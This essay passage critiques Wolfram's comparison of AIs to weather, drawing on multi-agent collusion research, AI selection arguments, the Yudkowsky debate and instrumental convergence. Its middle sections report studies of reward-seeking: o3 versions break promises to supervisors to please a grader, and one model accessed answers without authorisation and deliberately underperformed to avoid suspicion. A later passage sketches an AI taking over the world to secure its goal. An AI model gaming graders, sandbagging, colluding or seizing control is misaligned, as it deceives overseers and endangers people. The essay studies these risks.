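A group of AIs can also settle on an opinion that none of its members would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of agents using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent had a bias towards one opinion but also tended to follow the majority. The researchers found that conformity could drive a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. An agent that would choose the better opinion by itself may adopt the worse one when most of the others hold it, which helps keep the worse one in the majority. Adding more agents of this kind would increase the pressure to conform.

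*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is the most direct problem for Wolfram's balance, because AIs that are supposed to check one another might do better by cooperating at people's expense. They may not need to communicate to do this. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs competing to sell goods in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

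Markets have shown that programs can do harm without any one of them dominating. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that a large automated sell order had helped to set it off. In one 14-second period, high-frequency trading programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, passing many of them back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price of those futures began to recover after the exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading for five seconds. The crash was fairly similar to Wolfram's AI hurricane, but an important difference is that people had built the exchange with a way to halt trading.

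### Selection among AIs

Competition may also change what kinds of AIs there are. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and developed it with colleagues in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to pass to later generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AIs meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that selection will favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. Their examples include AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs, which happen to be harder to understand.

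If they are right, an ecosystem of competing AIs would be a source of the danger rather than a protection against it. Wolfram traces the "drive to win" to what AIs learn from people, and hopes a constitution can break that connection. But selection could produce a similar drive even in AIs that had learned nothing competitive from us.

One can object that people choose which AIs survive, so the process is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild, and breeders have mostly produced dogs that get along with people. How far this helps depends on what buyers can see an AI doing and whether they can reject it without falling behind competitors. A company will reject an assistant that openly steals from it, but it may well keep one that makes more money by methods nobody there understands, especially if its competitors already use it.

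### A balance that leaves people out

People could lose out even if the AIs kept one another in check and none turned hostile. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers, and they have less need to listen as AIs take over the work. For instance, if a hundred rival companies each replaced their staff with a different AI, the market would remain competitive, but the former workers would lose their bargaining power.

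*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. This criticism is fair, because a society in which millions of people had lost their income and influence might be too unstable to keep building data centres, and people would probably resist well before their influence was gone. But in both cases, people or a breakdown of society would stop the process. Other AIs would have no obvious reason to stop it, since a balance of power protects those who have some power of their own.

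## Can people live with AIs as they live with nature?

Wolfram relies partly on AIs holding one another in check, but he also thinks people can live among things they neither understand nor control, because they have always done so.

There is a good case that people can live with AIs as they live with nature. Farmers grew crops for thousands of years before anyone had a science of weather, and most people still couldn't explain why a storm arrives on a particular day. Wolfram writes that we might "attribute intentions to nature", but that nature is only following its rules, and he expects the same of AIs. He adds that science is only part of how people have made their world more predictable. They have also done much of it by building and controlling the places where they live, for example with roofs that keep out the rain whether or not anyone forecast it.

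In Bangladesh, for example, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, while one of similar strength killed about 4,000 in 2007. In a 2012 review, Haque and colleagues attributed the decline to early warnings, shelters and coastal embankments, among other things. People had made cyclones much less harmful without being able to stop them, which is roughly what Wolfram wants them to do with AIs.

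A rider can likewise manage without knowing how a horse works inside. But riders know a fair amount about what horses want and what frightens them, and people have bred horses for thousands of years to be easier to handle. A rider who couldn't tell whether a horse wanted to graze or to kill them would be much worse off.

### How much does a long history with nature count?

Wolfram grants that people evolved with nature but not with AIs, and that AIs may lack nature's rough equilibrium. Both concessions weaken his comparison more than he seems to think.

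Our main evidence that nature is fairly safe for humans as a species is how long we have survived. If the risk of extinction each year is r, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall applied this formula to the 200,000 years or more that humans have existed. They found that if the yearly risk from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

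The same calculation gives almost no reassurance about AIs. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even if AIs had carried a 40% risk of human extinction in each of the four years since, people would have had a 13% chance of surviving all four (0.6⁴). The risk was surely far below 40%, but we know that from what those AIs could do. Surviving them is very weak evidence that AIs are safe, especially more capable ones.

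After 1492, people in the Americas also encountered a part of nature that was new to them when Europeans brought smallpox and measles, to which nobody there had immunity. Together with conquest and forced labour, these diseases killed a very large share of the population. Many American societies did not survive smallpox, even though humanity as a whole coexisted with it.

### Fridman's objections

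When Wolfram compared AIs to nature on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, Fridman objected that AIs would compete with people for physical resources and could grow exponentially. Wolfram replied that viruses do this too. He also said that catastrophes leave survivors and called himself "an optimist".

The reply about viruses is partly right. A virus spreads exponentially only while it has enough people to infect. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune or dead, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. AIs have a similar limit for now because they need people to run the power stations and chip factories, but they would lose it if machines took over this work.

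Some diseases do wipe out whole species. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. The fungus can live on species that it doesn't kill, so it can survive after wiping out a species of frog.

Wolfram's point about survivors has the same weakness. Plenty of life survived the asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago, but about three-quarters of species died out, including *Tyrannosaurus*. The survival of life doesn't imply that any given species will survive, and people who worry about extinction are worried about humans. Wolfram's optimism may be justified, but it doesn't add to his argument.

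Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used an asteroid to make the opposite point. According to MIRI (2025), he dislikes the phrase "AI risk". If an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, he said, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk". An asteroid is also part of nature, and astronomers can predict its path very well. People would still try to deflect it, because predicting its path wouldn't make it safe to live with.

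### The debate with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky made that remark in his conversation with Wolfram, which came out on 11 November 2024. According to the summary in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity mainly because alignment is hard and AIs may develop goals that differ from human values. Wolfram acknowledged possible risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears.

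Wolfram and Yudkowsky took a long time to reach this disagreement. The first two hours covered consciousness, truth and quantum mechanics, among other things, and the part on goals began about two hours and 50 minutes in. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post on LessWrong, describes the first hour as incredibly frustrating but credits Wolfram with asking relevant questions from the second hour on. Several commenters there criticized him for not having read Yudkowsky's earlier work, and some also found Yudkowsky hard to follow. Another listener's blog post, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), is less critical of both men and says they had begun to understand each other by the fourth hour.

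It isn't clear from these accounts whether Wolfram compared AIs to the weather in the debate. The discussion turned to analogies between AI risk and biological systems at about 3:56, and according to the blog post, Wolfram regards the universe as smarter than he is, which would fit the comparison. But the listeners mostly paraphrase, so their accounts are a poor guide to exactly what either man argued. Yudkowsky's argument is easier to get from his own writing.

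### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a chess match between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and a much weaker player. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

Chess ratings let us make this kind of prediction numerically, without knowing any of the moves. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

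The weather doesn't steer towards any outcome. If people build an embankment, the next cyclone won't adapt to get round it. But a strong chess program responds to every defence by searching for a move that beats it, and we should expect a capable AI with a goal to do the same with whatever people put in its way. Wolfram's advice to arrange civilization so that surprises don't matter therefore works much better against cyclones than against such an AI.

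A commenter on the LessWrong post complained that Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on it. Chess suggests that the commenter is right, because a program's play may be irreducible and the program will still win. In Wolfram's terms, the opponent's predictable loss is a pocket of reducibility.

But chess is an easy case, because the programmers gave the program its goal and everyone knows what counts as a win. To apply the argument to an AI in the wider world, we would need some reason to think that it has a goal, that it is capable of reaching that goal, and that reaching it would be bad for us.

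### What does it mean for an AI to want something?

According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram spent much of the debate on what "wanting" means and whether the word makes AIs sound too human. The listener who wrote the piece found this tiresome, but the question is fair, because we can say that water wants to run downhill without thinking that rivers have plans.

In 1890, the psychologist William James illustrated what it means to have a goal by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If someone puts a card in between, the filings just press against it, whereas Romeo finds a way over a wall between him and Juliet. On this view, something has a goal to the extent that it changes its route when circumstances change and still arrives at the same end. We can test for this without deciding whether the thing has feelings.

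*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of language models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models learn to do what their developers intend or whatever they believe the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't show which, because both kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

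So the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model may disbelieve such claims in its instructions or recognise a test. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

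They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. It nearly stopped breaking promises when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. Believing that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, since the 87% was close to its rate before it had read any invented documents.

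The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their behaviour changed less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This is good evidence that the training made them more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone in authority.

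In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

None of this shows that o3 pursues one fixed goal everywhere. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. These versions also lacked the safety training that models get before release. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as to avoid being changed.

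Still, the experiment offers a practical answer to Wolfram's question about wanting. If we change what a model believes about the grader and its behavior changes to match, then it is useful to describe the model as aiming for the grader's approval, regardless of what happens inside it. We couldn't run this experiment on a hurricane because a hurricane has no beliefs to change.

The result also makes AIs easier to predict in one way, because someone who knows what a model expects its grader to reward can make a good guess about what it will do. But tests of its good behaviour become less informative, because a model that aims at approval will behave well when it expects to be graded, whereas the weather doesn't change because someone is measuring it. Højmark and colleagues mention a case reported by Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately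 submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task. More training of the same kind may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get full marks.

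### Is an arbitrary goal dangerous?

Yudkowsky worries about almost any goal an AI might have, even a harmless-sounding one such as pleasing a grader, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and an AI whose goal is to win at chess can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

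A small example shows why staying switched on is useful for most goals. Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on and pick one of nine other outcomes. If its goal ranks all ten outcomes at random, shutting down will come first for only 10% of goals, and the AI does best by staying on for the other 90%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

These results apply to agents that always choose the best option for a randomly chosen goal. Developers don't choose goals at random, and an AI that would rather stay on doesn't need to harm anyone to do so. The argument still has to show why keeping options open would lead an AI to kill people.

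A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* tried to supply that step. The commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to make a copy of a strawberry that is exact down to its cells. This might take decades of new technology, and a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin the plan. If taking over the world gave the AI a better chance than leaving people alone, it would take over the world. The post's author replied that disabling all the nuclear weapons would surely be easier. The commenter answered that people would repair them, so the AI would have to guard every uranium stockpile or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good. An AI that could do either would more or less have taken over the world already.

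This argument is clever, but it assumes an AI that cares about the last few percentage points of certainty and is willing to plan over decades. An AI told to book a flight by tonight gains nothing from preventing a nuclear war in 2050. The post was written by someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but who had the same doubt and couldn't see why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough". Telling an AI to build as much manufacturing capacity as possible might have that effect, but it is less obvious that telling it to design a safe fusion reactor, without building one, would.

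Wolfram's intuition, as this listener understood it, was that the full range of possible goals would be like the full range of possible mollusc shells, each with some role in its environment. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argued that molluscs have produced nearly every shape that a simple rule of growth allows, which suggests that natural selection didn't need to pick out a few good ones.

The comparison with shells is weak because a mollusc has too little power for the shape of its shell to matter to us. The danger of a goal depends largely on the power of the system pursuing it. A chess program with the goal of killing everyone would be harmless if it could only move chess pieces. But an AI that ran a country's water supply could kill many people even if its goal were only slightly wrong.

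According to the post, such mistakes are the more likely danger because people are bad at building AIs that work as intended. In its account, Wolfram came fairly close to the same worry, since he took seriously the idea that small accidental quirks in a learning process could lead to behaviour nobody wanted. If so, he and Yudkowsky disagree more about how often unintended goals would be fatal than about whether AIs will end up with them.

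### Choosing to build AIs

Unlike the weather, AIs exist because people choose to build them. Wolfram anticipates a version of this objection to his comparison. He writes that we imagine we can choose the laws of AIs but not the laws of nature, and he thinks neither belief is quite right.

Wolfram argues from his project in fundamental physics that we perceive the laws of nature we do because of the kind of observers we are. Even if he is right, this doesn't help people reduce the number of hurricanes. He also argues that people can choose the underlying rules of AIs but still be unable to determine their final behaviour, because of computational irreducibility.

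That second answer is a good reply to anybody who thinks writing the rules is enough. The reward-seeking experiments support it, since OpenAI chose how to train o3 and presumably didn't intend it to break promises for a score. But the answer applies only once people have decided to build an AI and let it run. Before that, they can decline to build it, build a weaker one, or wait until they understand it better.

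People have made choices like this before without being able to predict the results in detail. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They couldn't forecast the weather more than a couple of weeks ahead, but they knew enough to stop making the damage worse.

AI may be harder to limit, because it is worth far more money and countries may fear that their rivals won't hold back if they do. A few companies and governments also decide which of the most capable AIs get built, and people outside them, such as a farmer in Kenya, have about as little say in that as in the weather.
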